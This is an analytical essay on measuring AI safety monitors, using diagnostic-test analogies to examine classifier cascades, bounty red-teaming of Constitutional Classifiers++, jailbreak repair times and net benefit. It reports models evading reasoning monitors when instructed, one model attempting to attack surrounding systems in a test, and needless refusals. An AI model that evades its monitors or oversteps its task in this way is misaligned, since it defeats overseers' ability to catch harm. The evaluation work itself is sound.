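Figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that classifiers in a cascade often share false alarms in live traffic. The first classifier in their older cascade passed on about 10% of exchanges, and the whole cascade flagged 0.036%. If the two classifiers' false alarms were unrelated, the second would have had to flag 0.36% of production traffic when run alone. But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and the two other systems with a 0.1% setting flagged less than that in production. Assuming that few of the flags were true, the first classifier probably passed on at least a third of the harmless exchanges that the second would flag, rather than the tenth expected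 if their false alarms were unrelated. This isn't surprising, because a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one can fool both classifiers.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges is flagged. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score, so when the two stages make different errors, combining them can help catch attacks as well as remove false alarms. It can't help with attacks that the probe scores too low to pass on, because the classifier never receives them.

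The evidence that the probe and the classifier make different errors comes from about 7,000 exchanges in which people were trying to obtain dangerous information, so it concerns $c_D$. It does not show whether the two also disagree about harmless exchanges, which make up nearly all of the traffic. The same researchers could test this in their shadow deployment by running the classifier on a random sample of the exchanges the probe let through.

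OpenAI combines the two rules. Astra's first stage has several topical classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and it passes a conversation on to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. The system blocks nothing unless the reasoning monitor also flags the conversation. In the first stage, two classifiers that each miss 4% of the relevant conversations would together miss 0.16% if their misses are independent and 4% if they miss the same conversations.

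The guarded model's own refusals act as another monitor under the "either may flag" rule, since harmful help gets out only if the model complies and the monitors miss it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers, so that their errors would be less alike. If the model complied with 3% of harmful requests and the monitors missed 16%, about 0.5% would get through if the errors were unrelated, but the full 3% would if the monitors missed every request the model complied with. Separate training doesn't guarantee unrelated errors, because a well-disguised request may get past both. OpenAI could check whether the errors are related by running the monitors on only the harmful requests the model answered.

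## Tests against people and models that try to avoid detection

A scanner's sensitivity to tumours should stay the same from one year to the next if the patients are similar, because tumours don't change in response to the scanner. But people who want to misuse an AI model do respond to its monitor, dropping the attacks it catches and keeping the ones it misses. The monitor's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of attacks, so it falls as attackers learn, even if the monitor catches each kind as often as before. If everyone who used short attacks against the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had switched to automated red-team prompts, its sensitivity would have dropped from about 91% to 58%. It could fall further if somebody invents a kind of attack that isn't in any test set.

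Sensitivity to known attacks still matters because some people will copy an old jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests that repeat the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Passing these tests shows that earlier fixes still work, but it is little evidence of how the system will handle a new attack.

### Infections that escaped their tests

Most rapid malaria tests detect HRP2, a protein made by the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. Some parasites have lost the gene for it, so a person ill with malaria can test negative. At one Eritrean hospital in 2016, 80.8% of samples lacked both this gene and the gene for a similar protein, according to *Impact of seasonal variations in Plasmodium falciparum malaria transmission on the surveillance*.

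The tests themselves help these parasites to spread, because a patient with a false negative may go untreated and pass the infection on. Modelling predicts that relying on HRP2 tests alone will quickly favour parasites without the gene. The tests can't be the whole explanation, though, because many parasites in Peru had already lost the gene when hardly anyone there used HRP2 tests.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a rule for when to give up on the test. Jane Cunningham (2025), in *Responding to threat of pfhrp2/3 deletions*, explains that a country should switch when at least 5% of patients with falciparum malaria symptoms get a false negative because of the missing gene. The alternative test detects a different protein, LDH, but is less sensitive. Suppose the HRP2 test catches a share $Se_H$ of ordinary infections, the LDH test catches a share $Se_L$ of all infections, and a share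 $d$ of infections lack the gene. Switching catches more cases when

$$Se_L > (1-d)\,Se_H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > 1 - \frac{Se_L}{Se_H}$$

With sensitivities of 95% and 90%, for example, the break-even point is 5.3%.

To estimate $d$, health workers give both tests to a few hundred infected patients in each region, and a laboratory examines the samples on which the tests disagree. In South Sudan, 14 of 584 patients who were positive for LDH were negative for HRP2, but the laboratory confirmed missing genes in only two. Nearly all the others had a different species of malaria or no detectable parasite. In Kenya, almost 70% of the suspicious samples that reached the laboratory were too poor to analyse. But the two tests disagreed on only 65 of the 2,296 patients with a positive result, so the national figure was very unlikely to have exceeded 2.8%.

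A developer could copy this design by running a second monitor on a sample of traffic and having it read something different from the first. As in South Sudan, someone would have to investigate the cases where the two disagree before counting them as escapes.

Discovering how a test can be evaded doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed quickly. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (2025) reports malaria parasites with missing genes in 40 of 47 surveyed countries, three of which have switched tests. Few have switched partly because these parasites are still rare in most places (WHO, *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition*), but also because manufacturers haven't scaled up the alternatives, 15 years after researchers first detected the problem.

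Similarly, a chlamydia variant appeared in Sweden around 2000 to 2002 that lacked the stretch of DNA targeted by two widely used tests. Nobody noticed until 2006, when laboratory staff in Halland County investigated an unexpected 25% fall in cases. They ran a second test alongside their usual one, and 13% of the samples were positive only on the second, according to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*.

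*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared counties that used the affected tests with counties that used a third test, which could detect the variant. Between early 2004 and early 2006, the share of positive results fell from 7.8% to 6.7% in counties with the affected tests and stayed at about 7.8% in the others. The variant made up 20% to 64% of cases in counties with the affected tests and 7% to 19% elsewhere. About 8,000 infections went undetected in 2006. If a test caught 95% of infections with other strains and none with the variant, its sensitivity would have been 34% in the county where the variant made up 64% of cases.

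If every county had used the affected tests, the fall in positive results could have been mistaken for a fall in infections. A company that runs the same monitor on all its traffic has no comparison group like the counties that used other tests. Sweden's mixture of tests also limited the damage, because counties could switch to a test that worked while manufacturers redesigned the others.

Unlike a germ, a person can study a monitor, look for weaknesses on purpose and publish a working attack the same day. The chlamydia variant arose by chance and took about five years to spread. After a survey like Kenya's, WHO recommends another in two years, which would be far too slow for jailbreaks. A second target also protects better against a germ than against an attacker. A malaria parasite without HRP2 still makes LDH, but an attacker who suspects there are two monitors can search for something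 that gets past both.

### Feigned illness

People who fake symptoms are a closer match for attackers, because they may know how the test works. According to *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues, 2008), lawyers in brain-injury cases routinely prepare their clients for psychological tests.

The researchers asked 90 healthy volunteers to fake memory loss. Some received no advice, some received a list of real symptoms, and some received both the list and advice about the tests. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 27% of real patients, the best test caught 88% of the volunteers who received no advice about the tests and 68% of those who received it. At a stricter threshold, which wrongly flagged 10% of real patients, it caught 63% and 42%, respectively.

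Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory* for a questionnaire designed to expose exaggerated symptoms. It caught 89% of volunteers with no preparation, 98% of those who had learned the symptoms and 78% of those who had learned how such tests work. Each group had only 45 people, so the difference between 89% and 78% could be due to chance. The difference was larger at a higher threshold, which caught 78% of the unprepared group and 58% of the group that knew about the tests.

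Knowing about the test helped people escape detection in both studies, but knowing about the illness didn't. This suggests that a study of a monitor should state what its testers knew about the monitor as well as how much chemistry or biology they knew. Results from experts who know nothing about the monitor may overstate how well it works. Coaching doesn't defeat every test, though. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis in which a long-established personality questionnaire could still detect coached fakers.

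An attacker can send a monitor thousands of requests and learn each time whether it blocked the answer, whereas even a coached volunteer takes a diagnostic test only once.

### The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++

A company can measure how a monitor performs against such people by paying some of them to attack it. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for attacks on four successive systems. Participants looked for a single method to make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it obtained answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Language models graded the answers.

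| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final system, probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the older design's, but it rests on a single vulnerability. If the two were equally hard to beat, 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none wouldn't be very surprising. To put a number on this, take the 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together. The final system received 22.2% of the attempts, so under equal difficulty each vulnerability had a 22.2% chance of being found there. The probability that the final system would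 have had at most one is

$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15$$

Researchers usually want this probability (the one-sided p-value) to be below 0.05 or 0.025. The 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate runs from less than 1% to about 180% of the older design's rate, so the counts are compatible with either a huge improvement or a system that is somewhat easier to beat. If the final system had received 695,000 attempts too, and had failed three or four times, the p-value would have been between 0.01 and 0.025.

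The difference between the final system and its two immediate predecessors is even less certain. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal one vulnerability or none almost half the time.

Pooling the three later systems gives a stronger comparison, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000 and a p-value of about 0.045. There is a reason to group them, since they all judge the answer together with the prompt, but someone who chooses a grouping after seeing the results can often find one that reaches significance.

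All of these calculations wrongly treat attempts as independent. Participants in the final campaign made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. At that rate, most attempts were probably small changes to the previous one. A person who has found one weakness may also use it in several successful attacks. If five people had found all 13 vulnerabilities in the older design, it would have had five independent successes, and comparing those with the one in the final system would give a p-value of 0.60.

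The count of attempts also depends partly on the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, so they counted only the attempts of participants for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries. The denominator would therefore exclude a participant whose queries nearly all got through.

The campaigns also differed in other ways. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with grading rubrics. They raised rewards for attacks that worked on every question and cut them for attacks that worked on only a few. The practice material should make participants more effective, which would make the final system's low rate more impressive. Smaller rewards for partial success might discourage people from submitting attacks that still counted as high-risk.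 The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system. The newer model may be better at refusing on its own, but the researchers cite earlier evidence that the classifiers matter most.

The final design also did better on stored jailbreak exchanges, where combining a probe and a classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. But stored attacks can't adapt, so this test can't replace the bounty results.

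Who takes part in a test may matter more than how many attempts they make. In 569,000 attempts on the cascade, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is spectrum bias among attackers, where even a large test with one group can be poor evidence of how the cascade will perform against a more skilled group.

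### External tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had several groups test ChatGPT agent before its release in July 2025, and their results varied with what each group knew.

Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous biological information out of an early version of the product. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all of the defences. It judged the product more resistant than others it had tested in a comparable way. Finding no complete attack in 40 hours is limited evidence, though, because it is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 13 hours.

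The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. The first rounds used an older model, o3, with earlier defences, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had given the institute information that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including the monitor's written reasoning and the text of its policy. The testers were therefore comparable to the coached participants in studies of feigned illness.

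Outsiders would have had more trouble finding the seven attacks, so the result is in one sense harsh on the system. But secrets can leak, and persistent attackers can work out some of a monitor's rules by trial and error. A system that holds up against informed testers therefore deserves more confidence than one that holds up only against people who are guessing.

OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing. The patches changed the monitor, so the earlier test results no longer apply to it exactly. It is also unclear how many attacks remain. The number found in each round would help in judging this, but OpenAI published only the total. Counts of four, two, one and none would suggest that the testers were running out of ideas, while one, two, two and two would suggest that they could have kept finding attacks.

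If every test ends in a repair, the published result will be "found and fixed" however weak the first version was, so the test can hardly count against the product. The solution is to test the repaired product again, with new testers or at least new attacks, and to report that result separately.

### Time, cost and repair

Sensitivity treats every attack as one pass through the monitor. An attacker who can keep trying needs to get through only once. If each attempt had an independent 99% chance of being caught, someone with 100 attempts would get through at least once with probability

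$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

How much work a success takes is therefore more informative. Cunningham and colleagues report that the single vulnerability in their final system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of any of their systems. That comparison favours the final system almost automatically, because the minimum for the older design is the fastest of 13 successes, which would usually be shorter than a single time even if the two systems were equally hard to break. On average, though, four universal jailbreaks for the older design took 27 hours each, and the five vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33. These times are also self-reported.

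A more basic problem is that discovery times leave out everyone who failed. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who leave before the event being studied occurs, and researchers handle it by dividing the number of events by everyone's total time under observation. Here that gives one vulnerability per 1,736 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. Even 310 hours is about ten times the 30 hours that the successful participant reported.

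A developer can also ask how much money, access and quality an attacker gives up to succeed. If a skilled attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, 1,736 hours cost about $174,000, far more than the largest bounty. Participants may have spent much of that time learning, though, and some would have worked for less. Once the attack is public, the cost falls to almost nothing for everyone else.

Bans make it harder to beat a monitor through repeated attempts. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts, an attacker who loses the account after ten flags has about a 10% chance of getting through first, compared with 63% for someone allowed 100 attempts. OpenAI tested its enforcement process by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. The process queued every active tester for human review, and the reviewers banned them all. However, attackers can open new accounts, and the test doesn't show how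 many innocent users the same process would ban. Bounty programmes don't measure the effect of bans, because participants can keep trying after a refusal.

An attack can also make the answers it obtains less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A monitor that forces attackers to use methods like these has some value even when the attacks get past it, but the difference between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

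Time to repair matters because attacks spread. Suppose one person uses a new jailbreak on the first day and the number of users doubles daily. A repair after 7 days limits it to 127 uses, while a repair after 14 days allows more than 16,000. Time to repair is measured from when the attack first works, so it includes the time before the company notices. The Swedish chlamydia variant went unnoticed for about four to six years, and the redesigned tests arrived in January and June 2008, a little over a year after its discovery. Better surveillance can shorten the time before discovery. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection in the Aptima Combo* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports finding a different variant, which escaped another chlamydia test, in one Swedish county while it still accounted for only two of 158 cases.

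Average sensitivity can hide short periods when a monitor performs badly. A monitor that catches 99% of attacks for 50 weeks of the year and 10% during two weeks with an open vulnerability has an average sensitivity of about 96%, if attacks are spread evenly over the year. Its sensitivity is only 10% against attackers who wait for those two weeks.

Fast repair is particularly valuable when an attacker needs help over a long period. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to question the model for weeks or months. If each vulnerability lasted a week before repair, a two-month project would need about nine of them. At the rate in Anthropic's campaign, one vulnerability per 1,736 hours, finding nine would take more than 15,000 hours. If repairs took two months, one vulnerability would be enough. This estimate is uncertain because the rate is based on a single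 event, and it assumes that each new vulnerability is as hard to find as the last. Still, it shows why a company might prefer a monitor it can repair in a day to one that is slightly more sensitive.

OpenAI's rapid remediation team for ChatGPT agent learns of new jailbreaks from social media, a bounty programme and production traffic. The system card describes the team's procedure but gives no repair times. Publishing the median time from first report to working patch would take little effort and give attackers little useful information.

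### When the guarded model changes

A monitor can lose validity without any outside attacker, for example if it reads a model's written reasoning and a newer model writes down less of what it is doing.

OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra writes down less that is incriminating and has more control over what its reasoning contains. In some tests where researchers told the model to avoid detection, the monitors missed what it did.

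OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they don't mean that Astra hides things in ordinary use. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company also saw no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. But even a better-behaved model is harder to check if the evidence of its bad behaviour is weaker.

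Malaria parasites that lack HRP2 are a better comparison here than people who fake an illness, because the parasites avoid the test without planning to. A model can avoid a monitor in the same way. If training shortens the model's written reasoning, or if the model can do more reasoning without writing it down, the monitor has less to read.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour that the model mentions in its reasoning and 30% of the rest. If the old model mentions 80% of its misbehaviour, the monitor's sensitivity is

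$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

If the new model mentions only 40%, the sensitivity falls to 54%, although the monitor is unchanged. The number of true flags falls by 31% even if the model misbehaves as often as before, which is why Astra's lower flag count in OpenAI's simulation was hard to interpret.

The monitor therefore needs a new accuracy study, as well as the usual bench checks, whenever the guarded model is updated. The study should use examples of misbehaviour from the new model, because transcripts from the old one still contain the informative reasoning and would give the old result. Such examples become harder to collect as models improve. One way to get them is to tell the model to misbehave and avoid detection, but instructed evasion, like instructed lying, may not resemble what a model does without being told to.

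A clean result from these tests also has limits. In a note added to Astra's system card six days after release, OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. For monitoring, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that don't rely on written reasoning. The malaria surveys suggest how to use them. If a company runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning alongside one that checks its actions or internal activations, a growing number of cases that only the second catches would be an early sign that the first is failing.

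## Studies of whether acting on a monitor's flags reduces harm

A monitor can flag most harmful exchanges and still prevent little harm, because the people it stops might never have hurt anyone or might get the same help elsewhere. The same problem can occur with medical tests, as it did with cancer screening in babies.

### Neuroblastoma screening in infants

Neuroblastoma is a childhood tumour that seemed ideal for screening. Woods (2021) reports in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* that about 90% of children who fall ill with it have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and that doctors cure about 90% of those diagnosed before 18 months. Kyoto began testing babies' urine in 1973. Katanoda (2016) recounts in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* that a study published in 1984 reported a rise in patients' survival there from 17.1% to 72.2%, and Japan extended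 the programme nationwide.

Survival was the wrong measure of neuroblastoma screening because some of the tumors that screening finds would have disappeared without treatment. Patients with these tumors would have survived the disease anyway, so counting them raises the survival rate even if screening prevents no deaths.

Researchers in Quebec offered neuroblastoma screening to about 500,000 babies and compared them with 2.4 million children born in places without it. Doctors diagnosed 118 cases in Quebec, compared with an expected 54.5. But neither advanced disease nor cases after the first birthday fell. Neuroblastoma killed 4.8 children per 100,000 in Quebec and 3.3 to 5.3 per 100,000 in the other areas. A German study found 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births with screening and 3.8 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

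Quebec's death rate corresponds to about 24 deaths. If those deaths had occurred among the 54.5 expected cases, survival would have been 56%. Because there were 118 cases, survival was about 80%, even though screening hadn't saved anyone.

Woods explains that most of the tumours found by screening would have regressed or responded to mild treatment anyway. The deadly ones often grew too fast to catch, didn't release the chemicals the test detects, or resisted treatment even when small. *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* reports that Japan stopped national screening in 2003. By waiting for proper studies, the United States and Canada spared an estimated 9,200 children unnecessary treatment.

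A company could misread its bans in the same way. Suppose it bans 1,000 accounts for asking about weapons, and one of the owners later attacks somebody. If it lowers the threshold and bans 10,000 accounts, mostly those of curious people, the share of owners who go on to attack will probably fall, and the bans will look more effective. To find out whether the bans reduce attacks, the company would have to compare the number among all its users with the number in a similar population without the monitor.

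### Trials of diagnostic tests

Medical researchers can make such a comparison with a randomised trial. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes the basic version, in which researchers randomly assign each patient to one of two tests, doctors act on the results, and the researchers compare how the patients fare.

These trials seldom find a benefit. El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues (2017) examined a random sample of 103 in *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies*. Only 12 found a statistically significant difference in an outcome that matters directly to patients, and only one of the 41 that counted deaths found a significant effect on them. However, just two of the other 40 were large enough to detect a 25% reduction in deaths reliably, so most of them can't show whether the test was useless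 or the trial was too small.

Screening trials have a similar record. AuntMinnie's *Study questions evidence that screening reduces mortality* reports on a review of 39 screening tests for major diseases. Few of the tests had trial evidence that they reduce deaths from the disease they screen for.

Some trials show why a diagnostic test didn't help patients. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of PET scans for lung cancer patients awaiting surgery. The scans correctly identified people whom an operation couldn't help, but just as many patients had their chests opened as without the scans, because surgeons still wanted to confirm the findings the usual way. In another trial, a quick test for viruses didn't speed up treatment because doctors waited for the slower bacterial results. But when a better way of lighting the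 bladder revealed more early tumours, surgeons treated them at once and fewer tumours came back.

A test that changes doctors' decisions may still not help patients. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* cites an analysis of many diagnostic trials, which found no correlation between a test's effect on doctors' decisions and its effect on patients.

For a monitor, the steps from flag to outcome can be written as a product. Let $Se$ be its sensitivity, $a$ the share of true flags that somebody (or some software) acts on, and $e$ the share of those actions that prevent the harm. Then

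$$\text{share of harm prevented} = Se \times a \times e$$

In the PET trial $a$ was close to zero, and in neuroblastoma screening $e$ was close to zero. A monitor with 90% sensitivity prevents 9% of the harm if half of its true flags lead to action ($a$ = 50%) and the action has a 20% chance of working ($e$ = 20%). Raising the sensitivity to 99% increases this to only 9.9%, while doubling $e$ increases it to 18%. Automatic blocking sets $a$ to 100% but leaves $e$ uncertain, since a blocked user can reword the request or switch to another company's model. The formula also leaves out deterrence, since some people may not try if they know a monitor is running.

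### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself, Newsday reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president for global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They decided against a referral because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after the police had released her name.

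This would count as a success in an accuracy study, because the monitor flagged the account and the reviewers agreed. Any failure came later, in the decision not to call the police or in the ban that didn't keep her off ChatGPT. The police had already dealt with her over her mental health, and nobody knows whether a call would have prevented the shooting.

Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. British Columbia has also sued. Its attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Without that history, the province can't judge for itself how clear the warning signs were.

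O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account to the police. That is a judgment about one case whose outcome is already known. A better test would apply the new criteria to every account banned for violence in the same period, using reviewers who don't know what any of the owners did next. This would show how many more names the police would have received, which matters because they could investigate ten far more thoroughly than ten thousand.

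### The retrospective test of the Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes, based on "retrospective testing", that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but it gives no method or figures for that testing.

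The natural way to do such a test is to replay the record of the incident and see whether the monitor flags it. This is like running a new cancer test on stored blood from people who later fell ill, which can show that the test would have been positive but not that an earlier diagnosis would have saved them. For an agent, we need to know whether the flag would have come before the break-in and what the agent would have done after a block. If the safeguards end the whole run, the agent can't do anything else, but if they refuse a single command, it may find another way in, and a replay can't show whether it would have.

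The claim also concerns safeguards for customers' use of OpenAI's products, but the break-in happened during a test, and a monitor can't prevent harm in activity it doesn't cover.

OpenAI may already have the data for a better study. It turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a simulation with decoy targets to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI has published figures only on the models' behavior, but because the safeguards monitored the runs without intervening, it could also report how many of Sol's attempts they flagged, how early, and how often they flagged runs in which Sol behaved properly.

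### OpenAI's test with novices

OpenAI came closer to measuring an outcome before it released ChatGPT agent in 2025. It hired contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave each two one-hour quizzes on making a biological weapon. For one quiz they could use search engines but no language model, and for the other they also had ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

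| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin (a plant poison) | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The difference was 5.8 points for abrin (confidence interval about −3 to +15) and −0.9 points for anthrax (about −13 to +11). The agent might have made no difference, or it might have raised scores by 10 points on either quiz.

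OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, which is about 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. It then tested whether the effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. That test can't show that an effect is small. The reverse test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations, gives p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax, so the study is decent evidence against a large effect on the anthrax quiz and borderline evidence against one on the abrin quiz. Reliably detecting an effect the size of the one observed for abrin, about a quarter of a standard deviation, would take roughly 250 people in each group.

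Later in the same document, OpenAI cites this test as showing that novices couldn't gain "significant uplift" and that the risk of leaking dangerous information bit by bit is therefore low. The test was too small to rule out anything less than a large effect.

The study also cannot show what the monitor contributed, because the guarded model was itself trained to refuse such requests and no group used it with the monitor off. The combined effect of the safeguards is unknown too, since unguarded access might have raised scores by 30 points or not at all. Quiz answers are also an indirect measure of the real outcome, because a person can describe a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out.

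### What false flags cost

Any block may also stop someone who meant no harm. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may get a chance to review a paused action and continue, so a false flag might take only a few seconds to resolve. When a program uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, and a night's work might be lost.

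Some false flags cause the kind of harm the monitor exists to prevent. For example, if a block delays a defender who is fixing a security hole, attackers have longer to exploit the hole.

Testers checking ChatGPT agent for biological risks reported 25 cases in which it seemed needlessly cautious. They were mainly looking for cases in which it was not cautious enough, so the count is a poor guide to how often ordinary scientists would be wrongly refused. A company could find out by asking a random sample of blocked users what they were trying to do and having experts review the exchanges.

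A wrongful ban harms a user more than a refusal does, since the user may lose stored work as well as access. Successful appeals give only a minimum count of wrongful bans, because many people won't bother to appeal. Independent reviewers could reassess a random sample of bans without knowing which ones the company had upheld.

False flags can also wear out the reviewers. Suppose a strict threshold gives them 56 flags, of which 6 are true, and a loose one gives them 508, of which 8 are true. If they recognise 90% of the true cases in the short queue, they act on 5.4 on average. If boredom and haste lower that to 60% in the long queue, they act on only 4.8, so the loose threshold prevents less harm. The 60% is a guess, but a company could measure the real figure by slipping known true cases into the queue.

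### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006, puts the benefits of true flags and the costs of false ones on a single scale. It starts from the lowest probability of harm at which acting would still be worthwhile, the threshold probability $p_t$. If stopping a real case brings a benefit $B$ and wrongly stopping a harmless one has a cost $C$, acting breaks even when $p_t B = (1-p_t)C$. One wrongful action therefore costs $p_t/(1-p_t)$ times as much as one correct action gains. With $TP$ true and $FP$ false flags among $n$ exchanges,

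$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

If the loose threshold from the last example blocks 8 harmful and 500 harmless exchanges per million, blocking has a net benefit only if preventing one harm outweighs $500/8 = 62.5$ wrongful blocks. A company that considers one prevented harm equal to 1,000 wrongful blocks gets a net benefit of $8 - 500/1{,}000 = 7.5$ prevented harms per million exchanges. If it considers one prevented harm equal to only 50 wrongful blocks, the net benefit is $8 - 500/50 = -2$, and the company would do better to switch the monitor off.

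The comparison with the strict threshold, which blocks 6 harmful and 50 harmless exchanges, looks like this:

| Wrongful blocks that one prevented harm outweighs | Net benefit per million, loose threshold | Net benefit per million, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 5.50 |
| 225 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| 1,000 | 7.50 | 5.95 |

At a ratio of 100, the loose threshold is better than no monitor but worse than the strict threshold. It produces two more true blocks than the strict threshold but also 450 more false ones, so it is the better choice only if one prevented harm outweighs more than 225 wrongful blocks. A decision curve plots net benefit across the whole range of ratios, so readers who disagree about the ratio can each see which option is best at theirs.

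The acceptable number of wrongful actions per harm prevented depends on what the company does when the monitor flags a user. If a wrongful ban is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a company that accepts 1,000 wrongful refusals to prevent one harm should accept only 50 wrongful bans.

The calculation so far counts every true block as a prevented harm, the same mistake made in the neuroblastoma programme. If only one in 1,000 of the people correctly blocked would otherwise have caused harm, the 8 true blocks prevent 0.008 harms, and blocking is justified only if preventing one harm outweighs 62,500 wrongful blocks. Neither an accuracy study nor a count of flags can show what fraction of correctly blocked people would have caused harm.

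### A randomised trial with harmless tasks

A trial can estimate part of this effect by measuring how often a monitor stops people who are really trying to complete a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides a model for the design. Its randomised trial had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, so it measured what they managed to do, which a quiz can't. Help from AI models made no significant difference to how many completed the core set of tasks.

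A trial of a monitor would need three groups, formed at random:

- people with internet access but no AI model
- people who also have an AI model without the monitor
- people who have the same model with the monitor

The second group's advantage over the first measures how much help the monitor could remove, and the third group's shortfall against the second measures how much it does remove.

The task can be harmless if the monitor is designed to flag it. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written constitution, so a developer could write one that bans, for example, growing a particular harmless bacterium that makes a coloured protein, then build the monitor the same way as the real one. Participants would earn a bonus for growing the bacterium and would have several weeks to try any trick to get past the monitor. The people judging the cultures wouldn't know which group each participant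 was in. Other participants could work on a permitted bacterium, with or without the monitor, to measure how much time false flags waste.

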